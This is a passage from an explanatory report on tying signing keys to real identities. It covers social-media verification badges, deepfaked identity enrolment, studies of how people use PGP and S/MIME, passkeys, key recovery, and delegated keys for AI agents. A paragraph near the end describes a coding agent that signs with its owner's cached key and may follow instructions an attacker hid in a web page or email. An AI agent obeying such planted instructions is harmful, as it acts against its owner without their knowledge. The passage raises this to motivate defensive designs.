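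The free badge therefore does little against targeted impersonation. Meta's description mentions no check of the name, so a scammer could open an account as "Anna Kowalska", post photos of his accomplice, and pass with the accomplice's real face. Babbs and Stewardson (2026), in *Meta's new "Facebook Verified" badge* for the British campaign group Clean Up The Internet, criticize the scheme for comparing only material that the user supplied. They also found no stated limit on how many accounts one face can verify, so one person might be able to verify many fake accounts. The UK's Online Safety Act requires the largest platforms to offer identity verification, and their larger worry is that the regulator's draft guidance is so loose that Facebook Verified would arguably meet much of it.

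*Account Verification on Social Media* (2023) notes that verification schemes aim to stop look-alike accounts and false claims of identity, and don't address stolen accounts. When attackers posted a bitcoin scam from Obama's account in 2020, the blue check still correctly marked the account as his.

### Domain names as usernames

Bluesky, a social network with about 45 million accounts, lets people use a domain name as their username, or handle. If Anna owns a domain, she adds a line to its settings containing her account's permanent identifier. The identifier's public record lists her handle and a public key. Her posts carry signatures that match the key, so an app can link a signed post to her domain without consulting Bluesky's staff. Usually the company that hosts the account holds the signing key, so Anna depends on the host's honesty and security.

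The system works well for names that people already know. An organization can also give its employees handles that end in its own domain, much like work email addresses, according to *Bluesky and the AT Protocol* (2024). By April 2025 more than 270,000 accounts had linked their username to a website, according to Bluesky (2025). But *Looking AT the Blue Skies of Bluesky* (2024) found that only 2.8% of the domains then in use as handles ranked among the million most popular. For the other domains, a stranger learns that the account's owner controls the domain, but the owner may simply have been the first to register it.

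Most users have never bought a domain and use a free handle ending in bsky.social, which Bluesky gives to whoever asks for it first. In late 2024, the researcher Alexios Mantzarlis found that 44% of Bluesky's 100 most-followed accounts had a lookalike. One lookalike was called officialmarkhammil, after the actor Mark Hamill. Syverson and Gerakines came across torproject.bsky.social while writing their paper and wrongly assumed that the Tor Project, which makes privacy software, ran it.

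Bluesky responded in April 2025 with a blue badge for "authentic and notable" accounts, and allowed selected organizations to issue badges too. The New York Times can verify its own journalists, and a reader who taps the badge sees who issued it. Syverson and Gerakines counted 7,835 verified accounts this September, about one in 5,700 accounts. Bluesky had verified 85% of them, and most of the other 19 verifiers were news organizations.

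They doubt that the badge can spread much further without losing its value. If anyone with modest resources can pass the test, an impostor with more resources can pass it too. And once everyone has a badge, it shows only that an account belongs to its owner, which doesn't help a reader find a particular Mark Hamill. They propose that verifiers vouch only within their own sphere, so that a newspaper confirms its reporters and a chamber of commerce confirms local shops.

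A European project, Eurosky, is trying something close to this on the same network. Eurosky's *mu Trusted Verifier Program* relies on universities, professional groups and other communities to vouch for their members, whether or not they are famous. Its 16 verifiers had approved 10,403 accounts by last month, according to bskycheck's *Eurosky and Mu Stats*, which is more than Bluesky's own program had in September. But Bluesky's app doesn't display Eurosky's check marks, so most of the people an impostor might fool won't see them.

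### False bindings and deepfaked applicants

| Binding | What a stranger learns | Who could create a false one |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified certificate | The legal name or pseudonym of the key's holder | A dishonest or hacked authority, a government, or an applicant with someone else's identity |
| X's paid check | The account has a paying subscriber | Anyone with a phone number and the fee |
| Facebook Verified | A face on video matched the profile's photos | Anyone who uses a real face with a false name |
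| Domain handle | The account's owner controls the domain | Anyone who hijacks the domain or registers a similar one |
| Bluesky badge | Bluesky or a named organization recognized the account | Bluesky or one of its verifiers |

AI gives impostors another way to attack enrolment. Many services now let people enrol from home by photographing an identity document and recording their face. An impostor can hold a fake up to the camera, or bypass the camera by feeding synthetic video directly into the app. In early 2024, Hong Kong police said fraudsters had used eight stolen identity cards to apply for 90 loans and register 54 bank accounts, and had used deepfakes at least 20 times to fool the facial recognition check.

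If an impostor enrols as Anna in this way, the authority certifies the impostor's key as hers, and Ben has more reason to believe the fake than if it were unsigned. Anna can have the certificate revoked, but only once she finds out about it.

Signatures can protect part of the process. Modern passports and many ID cards contain a chip with data that the issuing government has signed, including the photo. If the app reads the chip, a forged picture of a document is useless, because the forger can't produce the government's signature. A stolen passport still has a genuine chip, though, so only the face check can stop the thief. It is safest to enrol in person, or to use an official identity that the holder first obtained in person. EU rules take the second approach for wallets, but also allow a weaker existing identity combined with additional remote checks, which a deepfake would most likely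 target.

Facebook's free badge is more exposed because it involves no document. An impostor could fill a profile with Anna's public photos and answer the selfie request with a synthetic video of her. Meta doesn't explain in its announcement how it would detect such a video. Domain handles involve no face check, so an impostor would more likely use a cloned voice to call the domain company's support staff. Organizations that verify only their own members are the hardest to fool, since a newspaper, for example, already knows who works for it.

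### Who is left out

Only people whom a state already recognizes can get the strongest binding. The World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people have no official ID, most of them in sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia. Undocumented migrants in rich countries face the same obstacle. Others have valid papers but live in a country that offers no way to sign with them. The United States has no national ID card with a signing key, so neither Del Mastro nor her daughter could have had one.

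Platform badges exclude other people. Meta's are only for adults, X's costs money, and Bluesky's own badge requires an account to be notable, which rules out nearly everyone who might get a call from a relative's cloned voice. A domain name doesn't require identity documents or fame, but it does require a yearly payment. If Anna stops paying, somebody else can register her domain and use it as a handle.

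## What happened when ordinary people were given signing keys

Once a friend, a government or a domain name has tied a key to Anna, she still has to sign with it, and Ben has to check her signatures. Researchers have watched people attempt this since the late 1990s, nearly always with email. Most participants failed, usually because they misunderstood which key did what. Records of real use also suggest that people with working keys mostly don't use them.

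Most of this research was about secrecy rather than impersonation. Email software can encrypt a message with the recipient's public key to keep it secret, and sign it with the sender's private key so the recipient can check who sent it.

| Job | Sender uses | Recipient uses |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypting, so that only Ben can read Anna's message | Ben's public key | Ben's secret key |
| Signing, so that Ben can tell the message came from Anna's key | Anna's signing key | Anna's public key |

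Anna can't encrypt anything to Ben until he has made a key pair and she has his public key. She can sign without any help from him, but the signature doesn't help Ben until he gets her public key and uses it to check the signature. Both PGP and S/MIME can encrypt and sign messages. S/MIME is an email standard that relies on certificates from an authority and is built into programs such as Outlook and Apple Mail.

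### Twelve campaign coordinators

*Why Johnny Can't Encrypt* (Whitten and Tygar, 1999) describes the experiment that later researchers took as their starting point. It tested PGP 5.0, which had a good interface by ordinary standards, with labeled buttons and menus, to find out whether that was enough. The twelve participants, aged 20 to 49, all used email regularly and had attended college, but none could explain public-key cryptography beforehand. Each played the coordinator of a political campaign and had 90 minutes to email the candidate's secret itinerary, signed and encrypted, to five colleagues. The experimenter answered emails in the colleagues' names and had put their public keys on a key server in advance.

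Four of the twelve participants succeeded. Three accidentally sent the itinerary unencrypted, and one of them, who never found out how to encrypt, seemed to believe that the software had done it for him. Of the eleven who worked out how to encrypt, seven made the most common mistake, which was to use only their own public keys, so their colleagues couldn't read the messages. Two of the seven eventually got it right after fairly explicit hints by email. Another man made a key pair for each of his five colleagues, then used those keys to encrypt and sign his message.

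Whitten and Tygar had expected trouble of this kind after studying the program's icons. An ordinary key both locks and unlocks, so a picture of a key suggests that Anna can lock a message with hers and Ben can somehow open it. The icon for signing was a quill pen, which gave no hint that a key was involved. PGP also showed each key pair as a single icon, and three participants were afraid that uploading it would publish the secret half as well. (It would not have.)

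Everyone who managed to encrypt also managed to sign, though it was unclear whether signing meant anything to them beyond following the instructions. PGP 5.0 used one button to decrypt a message and verify its signature, so anyone who opened a signed reply automatically checked the signature. The experimenters couldn't tell whether people noticed the result.

Eight participants fetched their colleagues' keys from a server where anyone could post a key under any name, and only three wondered whether the keys were genuine. One of the three was reassured to see that the campaign manager had signed them all. Another worried so much about it that she made no more progress. Nobody used the validity ratings that PGP displayed. An impostor who had posted a key in a colleague's name would probably have fooled the five who never raised the question.

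Toward the end, the experimenter prompted three people to make a backup revocation certificate, a file the owner keeps to cancel a lost key. One of them canceled her real key and emailed the campaign manager to say she didn't know what to do next. One practiced on a spare key and thought he had finished. The third ignored the request.

### The same mistake 16 years later

Sheng, Broderick and colleagues (2006), in *Why Johnny Still Can't Encrypt*, gave PGP 9 to six novices. The makers had added a step-by-step guide for creating a key pair, and this was generally no longer a problem for participants, but none of them managed to encrypt or sign a message. PGP 9 was designed to encrypt in the background, and it didn't show people writing an email whether the message would be encrypted. To sign, they had to right-click a small icon in the corner of the screen, but the email window had no instructions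 for this. None successfully verified other people's keys either. Clicking "verify" wasn't enough, because they also had to sign the key, and they didn't see why.

Whitten and Tygar's participants wrote to people who already had keys. In real life recipients usually have none, so Ruoti, Andersen and colleagues (2015), in *Why Johnny Still, Still Can't Encrypt*, recruited ten pairs of friends, all university students. The two friends in each pair sat in separate rooms and used Mailvelope, a browser extension that adds PGP to webmail services such as Gmail. One had to send tax details, including a social security number, in an encrypted email, and the other had to reply with an encrypted confirmation code.

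One of the ten pairs succeeded with Mailvelope. They took the full 45 minutes and were the only pair in which someone had already learned about public-key cryptography. In two pairs, the first friend never sent anything with Mailvelope. In two others, the second friend received a block of scrambled text and didn't know they had to install software to read it. One student thought the block was an image garbled in transit. Only one of the failed pairs exchanged public keys, and they didn't know what to do with the keys.

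Seven of the ten pairs using Mailvelope, including the successful one, encrypted a message with the sender's own public key. Seven people had made the same error in a different program in 1999. One student exported his secret key and emailed it to his friend, together with the password that protected it. Mailvelope scored 34.5 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, below the 15th percentile of products tested that way.

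"After five minutes, I would have just given up and called," one student said. Calling is still quite a good plan, even though software can now clone voices, as long as the student dials a number he already has for his friend. Signing has to be almost effortless for people to choose it over a phone call.

### Letting software manage the keys

Simson Garfinkel, then a researcher at MIT, instead blamed much of the trouble in the 1999 study on the way PGP makes users vouch for each other's keys. In *Johnny 2* (2005), he and Robert Miller tested an alternative they called key continuity management. The sender's email program creates a key pair without asking and signs every message. The recipient's program relies on trust on first use, as GnuPG can, and colors the border of each message to show whether it is signed and whether the key has changed.

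Garfinkel and Miller tried this on 43 people with no experience of secure email. They reused the political campaign scenario, but added an impostor who posed as colleagues and asked for the secret schedule. Some of the fake messages came from a familiar address with a new key, some were unsigned although the colleague normally signed, and others came from an address the participant had never seen.

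The colored borders made people significantly less likely to fall for the impostor overall. Participants also understood and used the buttons for signing and encrypting, which few novices had managed with PGP. Messages from brand-new addresses still fooled people, though. The software cannot distinguish an impostor writing for the first time from a real colleague who has changed email provider. The Signal account in Marco Rubio's name would have got past the software in the same way.

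### Email at a German university

Stransky, Wiese and colleagues (2022) studied what people do over years, rather than in an hour in a laboratory. Their paper, *27 Years and 81 Million Opportunities Later*, analyzed 81,612,595 emails from 37,089 users at a large German university. Only 2.8% of the emails were signed and 0.06% were encrypted. About 2,000 users (5.46%) had ever used PGP or S/MIME, and S/MIME was six times as popular as PGP.

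Signed emails therefore outnumbered encrypted ones by more than 40 to 1. That may be because Anna can sign everything she sends but can encrypt only to people who have keys.

Even people who had overcome all the difficulties that defeated the students rarely encrypted their emails. Stransky and colleagues found that when both correspondents used S/MIME and had already exchanged certificates, so that each had the other's public key, they encrypted only 3.36% of the emails between them. The researchers also found that people who used several email programs signed and encrypted less, probably because each program needs its own copy of the key.

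Signing is almost certainly less common among the general public than at a university, which can supply its staff with certificates and whose computer scientists use PGP out of personal interest. A count of signatures also doesn't show how many recipients looked at them.

### Signatures on code

Programmers ought to be the group most able to manage keys, and they have good reason to sign their work, because a fake release in a trusted developer's name can infect thousands of computers. The Python Package Index, where Python programmers share code, used to let them upload a PGP signature with each package. In May 2023 the security engineer William Woodruff audited the previous three years of signatures, which came from about 1,070 keys. Around 30% of the keys were not on the main public key servers, and Woodruff could meaningfully verify only 36% of all the keys. The standard tool for installing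 packages had never checked the signatures. The index stopped accepting them within days of the audit.

Programmers mostly record their changes with a program called Git, which lets them type any author name, so anyone can publish a change under somebody else's name. A signature is the only part of the record that an impostor can't just type in. In *Claimed or Attested?*, a much larger count published this July, Mockus (2026) searched for signatures in World of Code, a research archive of 5.9 billion recorded changes, and sorted its 62.6 million authors by the best evidence available for each.

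| Evidence for the author's identity | Authors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No signed work | 30.6 million | 49.0% |
| Work signed only by a platform | 31.5 million | 50.3% |
| A personal signing key | 465,398 | 0.74% |

About half of all authors have signed work under their names, but very few signed it themselves. When a developer edits a file on GitHub's website, GitHub signs the change with its own key. That single key covers 30.4 million author names, and another platform key covers 12.6 million. GitHub's signature shows that GitHub processed the change, and a thief who has logged in to the account gets the same signature.

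The 0.74% is approximate. Mockus counted a key as personal if it signed for no more than 50 author names, and some of those keys are evidently shared. But the count covers only PGP keys, and leaves out the SSH keys that some developers use both to log in to servers and to sign their work, which made about 1% of the signed changes. Personal signing would still be uncommon after correcting for both.

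Mockus also checked how many personal keys a stranger could link to their owners. Of 398 keys chosen at random, a search of one large key server found 78. Only 39 of those, about one in ten of the original sample, listed an email address that matched the author's. Some of the missing keys may be available elsewhere, such as on the owners' GitHub accounts, but a verifier would have to know to look there.

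A signature next to a famous name can also mislead. A companion paper, *Scaling Author Identity Disambiguation to the World of Code* (Mockus, 2026), reports that changes naming Linus Torvalds as their author carry signatures from 938 different keys. This has an innocent explanation, since other developers copy his changes into their own projects and sign the copies. But a reader who sees Torvalds's name and the words "valid signature" can't conclude that he signed anything unless the software has also checked that the key is his.

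### Why people don't sign

Some of the failures came from poorly designed screens, which are easy to fix. Participants using PGP 9 couldn't find its hidden signing command, but they did create keys, for which the program had a good guide. The students in Ruoti's study kept switching between Gmail and Mailvelope's instructions, and nearly all asked for a tutorial inside the program.

The confusion about key pairs is more fundamental, since it led users of two unrelated programs to make the same mistake 16 years apart. It would do less harm to signing than to encryption, because someone who uses their own key instead of a friend's can't send the friend a secret, but their own key is the right one for signing. The dangerous error for signing is the one made by the student who emailed his secret key and password to his friend, since anyone who got hold of that email could have signed messages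 as him. A person who doesn't know which half of the pair is secret may also give it to a scammer who simply asks for it, without needing a fake voice or a forged signature.

Whitten and Tygar pointed out that people sit down to send email, not to manage their security, and will put off anything that gets in the way. Signing is especially easy to put off because the sender has to do the work, while the recipient gets the protection, and only when an impostor writes to them.

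People manage keys much better when the keys are useful to them. When Estonia had to replace the keys on its flawed ID cards in 2017, hundreds of thousands of people completed the fiddly update within weeks because they needed the card to deal with the state. Signatures also become common when they take users no effort. Tens of millions of authors on GitHub have work signed by a platform, but fewer than half a million hold a personal key that Mockus could identify.

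Finally, both the sender and the recipient have to take part. A sender can't encrypt a message to someone who has no key, as Ruoti's students discovered. But if Ben's program ignores Anna's signature, her message still arrives and reads normally, and she never learns that the signature wasn't checked. This can go on for years, as in Woodruff's audit, which found authors uploading signatures that hardly anyone could have checked.

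### Whether the software was to blame

PGP 5.0 had a good interface for its time, but its icons confused some participants, and PGP 9 hid its signing command. These experiments may be limited evidence about signatures in general, because the samples were small (six people in 2006 and twenty in 2015) and everyone was using the software for the first time. Ruoti's students spent an hour failing, but a regular user would go through that only once. Garfinkel and Miller's participants did much better once the software handled the keys.

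*Leading Johnny to Water* (2015), by Erinn Atwater and colleagues, also supports this view. They built a mock-up of Mailvelope that created and shared keys automatically, and users found it easy. Ruoti and colleagues doubted the result because the mock-up had the recipients' keys built in, so users never had to wait for a friend to set one up. Their own study had used the real Mailvelope, which its users rated 4.6 out of 5 on average, and they had judged its rivals to be about as easy, so it was a fair sample of what a novice could get in 2015. It still required people to manage keys by hand, which had defeated novices in 1999.

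Usability has improved little for email. In the blog post *Poor Johnny still won't encrypt*, the PGP user bfswa (2025) complains that most webmail services still have no built-in PGP support, with Proton a notable exception. In software development, newer tools replace personal keys with short-lived ones tied to an existing login. But in *Identity-Based Signing Shifts, Not Solves, Usability*, Kalu, Tran and colleagues (2026) examined about 3,900 discussions of problems and found that the difficulty had moved to configuration and verification.

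Hard-to-use software explains the laboratory failures well, but it doesn't explain why people at the university left their emails unencrypted. Correspondents who had working S/MIME and each other's certificates had already learned to use the software, yet they didn't encrypt more than 96% of their emails to each other. They may have forgotten, or thought the contents weren't worth protecting, or read their mail on a phone without the key. A better tutorial would have helped with none of these. Software that signs by default would help with the first two. It would have to come from the companies that make email programs and phones, since individuals have had 35 years to install PGP and few have done so. Messaging apps already create and use keys automatically, and the only step they leave to users is an optional comparison of codes.

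### How little of this tested impersonation

Much of the evidence about how ordinary people use keys comes from tests of encrypting messages rather than signing them. Ruoti and colleagues never asked anyone to sign a message. Whitten and Tygar did, but they couldn't establish whether participants understood why they were signing, or whether anyone read the result when the software checked a signature. Someone who can't encrypt a message may well be able to sign one, so the success rate of one pair in ten in the Ruoti study is weak evidence of how many families could sign their voice notes.

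Two of the experiments did include fakes. Sheng and colleagues sent participants text made to look like a message that PGP had decrypted and verified, and two of five people couldn't work out which messages were legitimate, even by comparing keys. Any scheme that displays its result where an impostor can imitate it may have the same weakness. Garfinkel and Miller's experiment comes closest to the situation signatures now face, because an impostor was actively trying to extract something. But he wrote plain emails and imitated fictional colleagues whom the participants had never met.

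None of the four experiments put participants under the kind of pressure Deborah Del Mastro faced, and none involved a live call or a participant's own relatives. Nobody in Whitten and Tygar's study was over 49 and nobody in Ruoti's was over 34, but people over 60 bear a disproportionate share of the reported losses to AI-related fraud. No session lasted more than an hour or two, so the experiments did not show what happens when someone loses a phone, forgets a password after six months, or receives a signed message from a friend whose key has changed.

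## Storing, recovering and stealing keys

A signing key has to last for years, even if its owner loses a phone or forgets a password. Since 2022, phones and computers have managed this for passkeys, the key pairs that log people in to websites and apps. People own billions of passkeys and have never had to look at one. They can't yet use passkeys to sign a message or a photo, but the way Apple and Google manage them is the best available guide to how ordinary people could keep a signing key and how an impostor could get it.

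### How a passkey works

Suppose Anna's bank offers her a passkey. Her phone generates a key pair for the bank's website alone, keeps the secret half and sends the bank the public half. She then logs in by the steps in W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026), a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium. The bank sends a random number, called the challenge. Her browser adds the address of the site that asked for it. Her phone checks her face, fingerprint or PIN, and then signs

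authenticator data ‖ SHA-256(client data)

where ‖ means that the second item follows the first. The client data contains the challenge and the site's address. The authenticator data contains a hash of the bank's domain name and a note of whether the phone checked who was using it. The bank checks the signature with the public key it has on file. The challenge is new each time, so an old signature is useless to a thief.

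The browser only uses the bank's passkey on the bank's own site, so a scammer who lures Anna to a copy of the login page can't use it to get into her account. A caller with her son's cloned voice might persuade her to read out a password, but she has no practical way to read out a passkey. Passkeys make it harder to hijack an account and use it to impersonate its owner, but many sites still accept a password as an alternative, and malware can copy the cookie that keeps a browser logged in.

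Some passkeys never leave one piece of hardware, such as a YubiKey, a small security key that plugs into a computer. Most people's passkeys are stored in a password manager that copies them to all the owner's devices. *State of Passkey Authentication in the Wild* (2026), a census of the 100,000 most popular websites, names Apple's, Google's and Microsoft's managers as the usual ones. Corbado, which sells passkey software, explains that keys made inside the iPhone's security chip can never leave it, so a copied passkey can't be one of them. Instead, the chip protects the keys that encrypt the password manager. Google also encrypts the copies it stores, so that neither the company nor an attacker inside it can use them (Google, 2022).

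### How many people have one

The FIDO Alliance, the industry body that promotes passkeys, estimates that 5 billion are in active use. That is more than 1,800 times the number of PGP keys that Ulrich and colleagues found on the key servers in 2009, though one person can easily have a dozen passkeys. The alliance's *The State of Passkeys 2026 Global Consumer and Workforce Report* (2026) also describes a survey of 11,000 adults in ten countries, 75% of whom had enabled a passkey on at least one account. The survey took place online, among people who regularly log in to accounts, so it probably overstates the share in the whole population.

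People who have a passkey don't always use it. The FIDO Alliance's (2026) press release about the same survey reported that 49% of people regularly use passkeys when they can. Records of real logins show lower use. The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Passkey Index October 2025* (2025) combined data from nine large companies, where 93% of accounts could have had a passkey, 36% did, and 26% of logins used one. The password manager Dashlane (2026) found that passkeys made up fewer than three in ten logins even at Google, which led its ranking. *Passkey Authentications Double but Adoption Still Slow* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that passkey logins in Dashlane's data had nevertheless doubled.

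Those numbers are modest for a login method but very high for public-key cryptography. At the German university that Stransky and colleagues studied, only 2.8% of emails carried a cryptographic signature.

### Why a passkey can't sign a voice note

Anna can't use her passkeys to prove that a voice note is hers, because her phone uses them only to sign logins. A login signature shows that she was logging in to her bank at a particular moment, and the signed data doesn't include the voice note. Ben couldn't check the signature anyway, because only the bank has the matching public key, and Anna has a different key pair for every site.

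A website can get around part of this by replacing the random challenge with the hash of a file, as *Using WebAuthn for Signing* by Yubico, the maker of YubiKeys, suggests. The signature then depends on the file. Delitz (2026), in *Passkey Signing*, points out that this is still a login signature, which only passkey software can read, not a PDF viewer. Anna's phone would also show her an ordinary login prompt, and she would have to trust the website to hash the file she meant to sign.

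A cleaner approach is to give her a second key pair. In *Add "sign" extension*, Lundberg (2024) proposed an addition to the web standard that would let a phone or security key create a signing key next to the passkey. The device would then sign whatever data it receives, without wrapping the data in login details, and ordinary software could check the signature. Yubico's *Signing Extension Preview* describes an early version for YubiKeys and lists email and Content Credentials among the possible uses.

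Yubico's version can also make any number of public keys from one device, using the same arithmetic as the elliptic-curve signatures described earlier. The YubiKey holds a secret number a, and its public key is the point A = aB. A server picks a random number t, publishes A + tB as a new public key, and sends the YubiKey a ticket from which it can work out t. The YubiKey then signs with a + t, which is the secret for the new key because (a + t)B = A + tB. Nobody who sees two of these public keys can tell that they came from one device. That protects Anna's privacy when she deals with companies, but her friends need a key they can recognize, so she would give them all the same one.

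No standard finished in 2026 lets people sign content this way. The version of *Web Authentication* that W3C completed on 25 August leaves the extension out. W3C's *PROPOSED Web Authentication Working Group Charter* (2026) would put signing within the scope of the next version, expected in the last quarter of 2028. Delitz reported in September that no stable browser supported the extension, and that existing passkeys can't simply be used for signing. Yubico warns against relying on its preview for real work. W3C's *Passkey Document Signing Community Group*, launched in August, is a separate effort to make such signatures legally meaningful, mainly for contracts. Delitz counted six participants, none of them a browser maker.

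Even with a finished extension, Ben would still need a trustworthy way to get Anna's public key, and his chat app would have to check her signatures and show him the result.

### Signing without keeping a key

Programmers have taken a different route, which avoids storing a key at all. They call it keyless signing, although it does use a key for a few minutes. In Sigstore, the best-known system, signing works like this:

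1. Anna starts the signing program and logs in with an account she already has, for example at Google or GitHub. The login provider gives the program a signed token with her email address.
2. The program generates a new key pair and sends the public key and the token to a certificate authority.
3. The authority checks the token and issues a certificate that connects the public key to Anna's address. The certificate expires after ten minutes.
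4. The program signs the file.
5. It records the signature and certificate in a public log that accepts new entries but doesn't allow anyone to change old ones.
6. It deletes the signing key.

Ben's software later checks the signature and the certificate, and checks that the time in the log falls within those ten minutes. He also has to tell it which address and login provider to expect, because anyone with a Google account can produce a valid signature under their own address.

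OpenPubkey, a related system, needs no certificate authority. Anna's program hashes her new public key and includes the hash in its login request, in a field that the provider copies into the token. The provider signs the token as usual, so its signature also covers her key.

Anna keeps no key that she could lose or that a thief could later find on her laptop. But anyone who can log in to her account can sign as her, and so could a dishonest provider. A thief's signatures would at least appear in the log, where she or a monitoring service could find them. The log also reduces privacy, because it publishes the signer's email address and the time of every signature. A programmer releasing software won't mind that, but few people would want a public record of when they send personal voice notes.

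Kalu and colleagues examined problem reports that users of five such systems posted on GitHub between November 2021 and November 2025. Two analysts coded 180 of the reports by hand, and GPT 5.1 applied their categories to the rest. On 80 reports that the analysts had set aside as a test, the model almost always agreed with them about whether a report concerned usability, but matched their more specific themes only 62.5% of the time.

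About three quarters of the reports, 2,965, concerned usability. Problems appeared most often in command-line tools (19%), followed by configuration and trust policies (15%). One user couldn't log in because their computer's clock was three minutes off. In another case, a signature failed its check and the program didn't show which rule it had broken. One system's instructions for checking signatures left out the required settings that name the expected signer.

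The reports show clearly where users struggle, but they are weaker evidence that the burden moved there from managing keys, since Kalu and colleagues didn't collect the same data on older tools. Almost half of the reports came from HashiCorp Vault, a general store for passwords and other secrets, and some of those may have little to do with signatures. Monthly reports fell in five of the eight projects studied, which could mean the tools improved or fewer people were reporting problems. The reports all come from engineers, who can edit a trust policy. For families, an app maker would have to set the policy in advance, and the app would still need to know which account belongs to Anna.

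### Losing a key

Cryptocurrency owners often lose their keys despite having a strong financial reason to keep them. Whoever holds the signing key to some bitcoin can spend it, and no company can replace a lost key. The analytics firm Chainalysis estimated in 2017 that owners had lost between 2.8 and 3.8 million bitcoin, or 17% to 23% of all the bitcoin that existed. Stefan Thomas, a programmer, had the keys to 7,002 bitcoin on an encrypted drive that allows ten password guesses. He lost the paper with the password on it, and by early 2021 he had used eight guesses.

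The estimate is rough because it relies largely on coins that haven't moved for years, and the public record looks the same whether an owner has lost the key or is just not selling. Many early owners also threw keys away when bitcoin was worth almost nothing. But most people would probably take less care of a key that signs voice notes than of one that holds their savings.

Losing a signing key is less serious than losing a coin, because Anna can make a new key and her old signatures remain valid. But it is hard to convince people that the new key is hers, since an impostor would also claim to have lost a phone. Each genuine loss gets her friends used to accepting such messages.

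People may also delete a key without realizing what it does. Some services now use passkeys to encrypt files as well as to log users in. The blog post *WebAuthn Level 3* relays a warning from Tim Cappalli, an editor of the standard, that deleting such a passkey can destroy the owner's photos and backups. He adds that the main password managers don't show this warning when they ask the owner to confirm the deletion.

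### Every way back in is also a way in

*A Catalog of User Authentication Patterns* (2026) lists two drawbacks of passkeys. A passkey that stays on one device is lost with the device, while one that syncs makes its owner dependent on Apple, Google or another platform. Any signing key poses the same dilemma. If Anna can't recover her key, she will eventually lose it for good, but if she can, someone who impersonates her may be able to recover it too.

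Apple and Google have worked hard to make their recovery difficult to abuse. A new Apple device can join Anna's account if one of her existing devices approves it. If she has lost them all, she needs her account password, a code that Apple texts to her phone number, and the passcode of an old device. Apple's *Secure iCloud Keychain recovery* describes how the company holds an encrypted copy of her passkeys that it can't read. The system destroys the copy after ten wrong passcodes. Google asks for a special PIN or the unlock method of the owner's Android phone.

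A scammer who clones Anna's voice and persuades her phone company to move her number to his own phone would get the text message but not the passcode. A thief who knows the passcode is more dangerous. In 2023 The Wall Street Journal described thieves who watched people unlock their iPhones in bars, stole the phones, and used the passcodes to take over the victims' Apple accounts. Apple responded in 2024 with an optional setting that requires a face or fingerprint scan for sensitive actions when the phone is away from familiar places.

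Key recovery is easiest to attack when a person decides whether to grant it, and that is also where AI helps an attacker most. In August 2023 hackers phoned the help desk that the contractor Cognizant ran for the cleaning-products company Clorox. According to Clorox's lawsuit, the staff reset passwords without checking who was calling, and the attack cost Clorox $380 million. Cognizant denies responsibility. The caller didn't need AI, but a help desk that tried to recognize employees by voice would be no safer against a cloned voice.

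Designers of cryptocurrency systems have tried many ways to recover keys. *SoK* (2026), a survey of key recovery for crypto assets, includes systems that rely on a 24-word phrase and a password, on a company that verifies the owner's identity, and on a waiting period in which someone can challenge a change of key. *0xPass* (2026), a design for accounts that work across several blockchains, calls the user's signing key a particularly vulnerable part of the system. To replace that key, users need either a long passphrase kept in a physically secure place, which they might lose, or a careful identity check, which someone else might pass.

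Anna could also split the key among friends, with a method that Adi Shamir published in 1979. Her software picks a random curve

y = s + c₁x + c₂x²

where s is the signing key, and the arithmetic wraps around at a large prime. It gives each of five friends one point on the curve. Any three points determine the curve and therefore s, while two points are compatible with every possible s and reveal nothing. She can lose touch with two of the friends and still recover her key. An impostor would have to fool three of them, which is more work than fooling one, though a cloned voice can make five calls in an afternoon.

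| Way to recover a key | How Anna can still lose it | What an impostor needs |
|---|---|---|
| None | She loses the device | The device and a way to unlock it |
| Phrase written on paper | She loses the paper | The paper, or a photo of it |
| Apple or Google account | She forgets the passcode or PIN | Her account and the passcode or PIN |
| Help desk | She can't prove who she is | A convincing call or document |
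| Pieces held by five friends | Three friends lose their pieces | Three friends who believe the story |

Recovery protects Anna best if it alerts her phone and all her contacts, and if the new key starts working only after several days. Someone then has time to call her and expose an impostor. But when Anna is recovering her own key, she can't sign anything during those days.

### When the right key signs the wrong thing

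An attacker can sometimes get signatures without copying the key. A security chip stops malware from extracting the key, but malware on the same device may still be able to make the chip sign. A YubiKey waits for a touch before it signs, which shows that somebody is there. But it has no screen, so the person touching it relies on the computer to show what they are approving.

In February 2025, North Korean hackers used this weakness to steal about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. They altered the web page staff used to approve transfers. The page showed a routine transfer, but the staff's hardware devices signed a different transaction that gave the hackers control of the funds. The signatures were valid and came from the right people, who did not know what they were signing.

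AI agents make this more common, because many people now want software to act for them. For example, GnuPG by default remembers the passphrase for a signing key for ten minutes after each use. During that time, a coding agent running under the owner's account can sign code changes without anyone typing anything. The agent may do something the owner never wanted, by mistake or because an attacker hid instructions in a web page or email that the agent read. Anna would have trouble proving that she never saw a message her agent had signed with her key, and a dishonest person could blame their agent for something they signed themselves.

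### Separate keys for AI agents

Anna can avoid lending her own key to her agent by having the agent generate its own key pair. She signs a short statement, called a delegation, that contains the agent's public key, what the agent may do, and an expiry date. The agent signs its messages with its own key and attaches the delegation. Ben's software checks Anna's signature on the delegation, the agent's signature on the message, and whether the message falls within the delegation's limits. Ben can then tell that the message came from Anna's agent rather than from Anna. If the agent misbehaves, Anna can cancel its key and keep her own.

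Several proposals build on this idea. W3C's draft charter mentions AI agents as one reason to add signing keys that are separate from passkeys. *The Open Tabs Standard* (Sander, 2026) applies the idea to payments on the Solana blockchain. The owner uses a passkey to authorize another key, which then signs the individual payment vouchers. It is one person's draft and not yet a standard.

In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) propose giving each agent an identifier with its own key, plus a time-limited delegation that ties its actions to a responsible human. Their system would reject an agent that exceeds its budget or permissions, or acts after its time runs out. It would also record a hash of the agent's AI model and compare the agent's behavior with that record, to detect whether someone has secretly swapped the model. They don't consider attacks that use stolen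 employee credentials, which matter a great deal here because a thief with Anna's key could write a delegation for his own agent.

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose a new kind of company that AI systems would run and identifiable humans would own. The company could sign contracts or spend money only with a digital certificate that traces back to its owners. An AI manager could delegate limited permissions to other AI systems. Arbel and colleagues argue that voluntary adoption won't be enough and that the law will have to require it. A legal requirement might deter a business whose agents defraud people, but a scammer in another country would not register.

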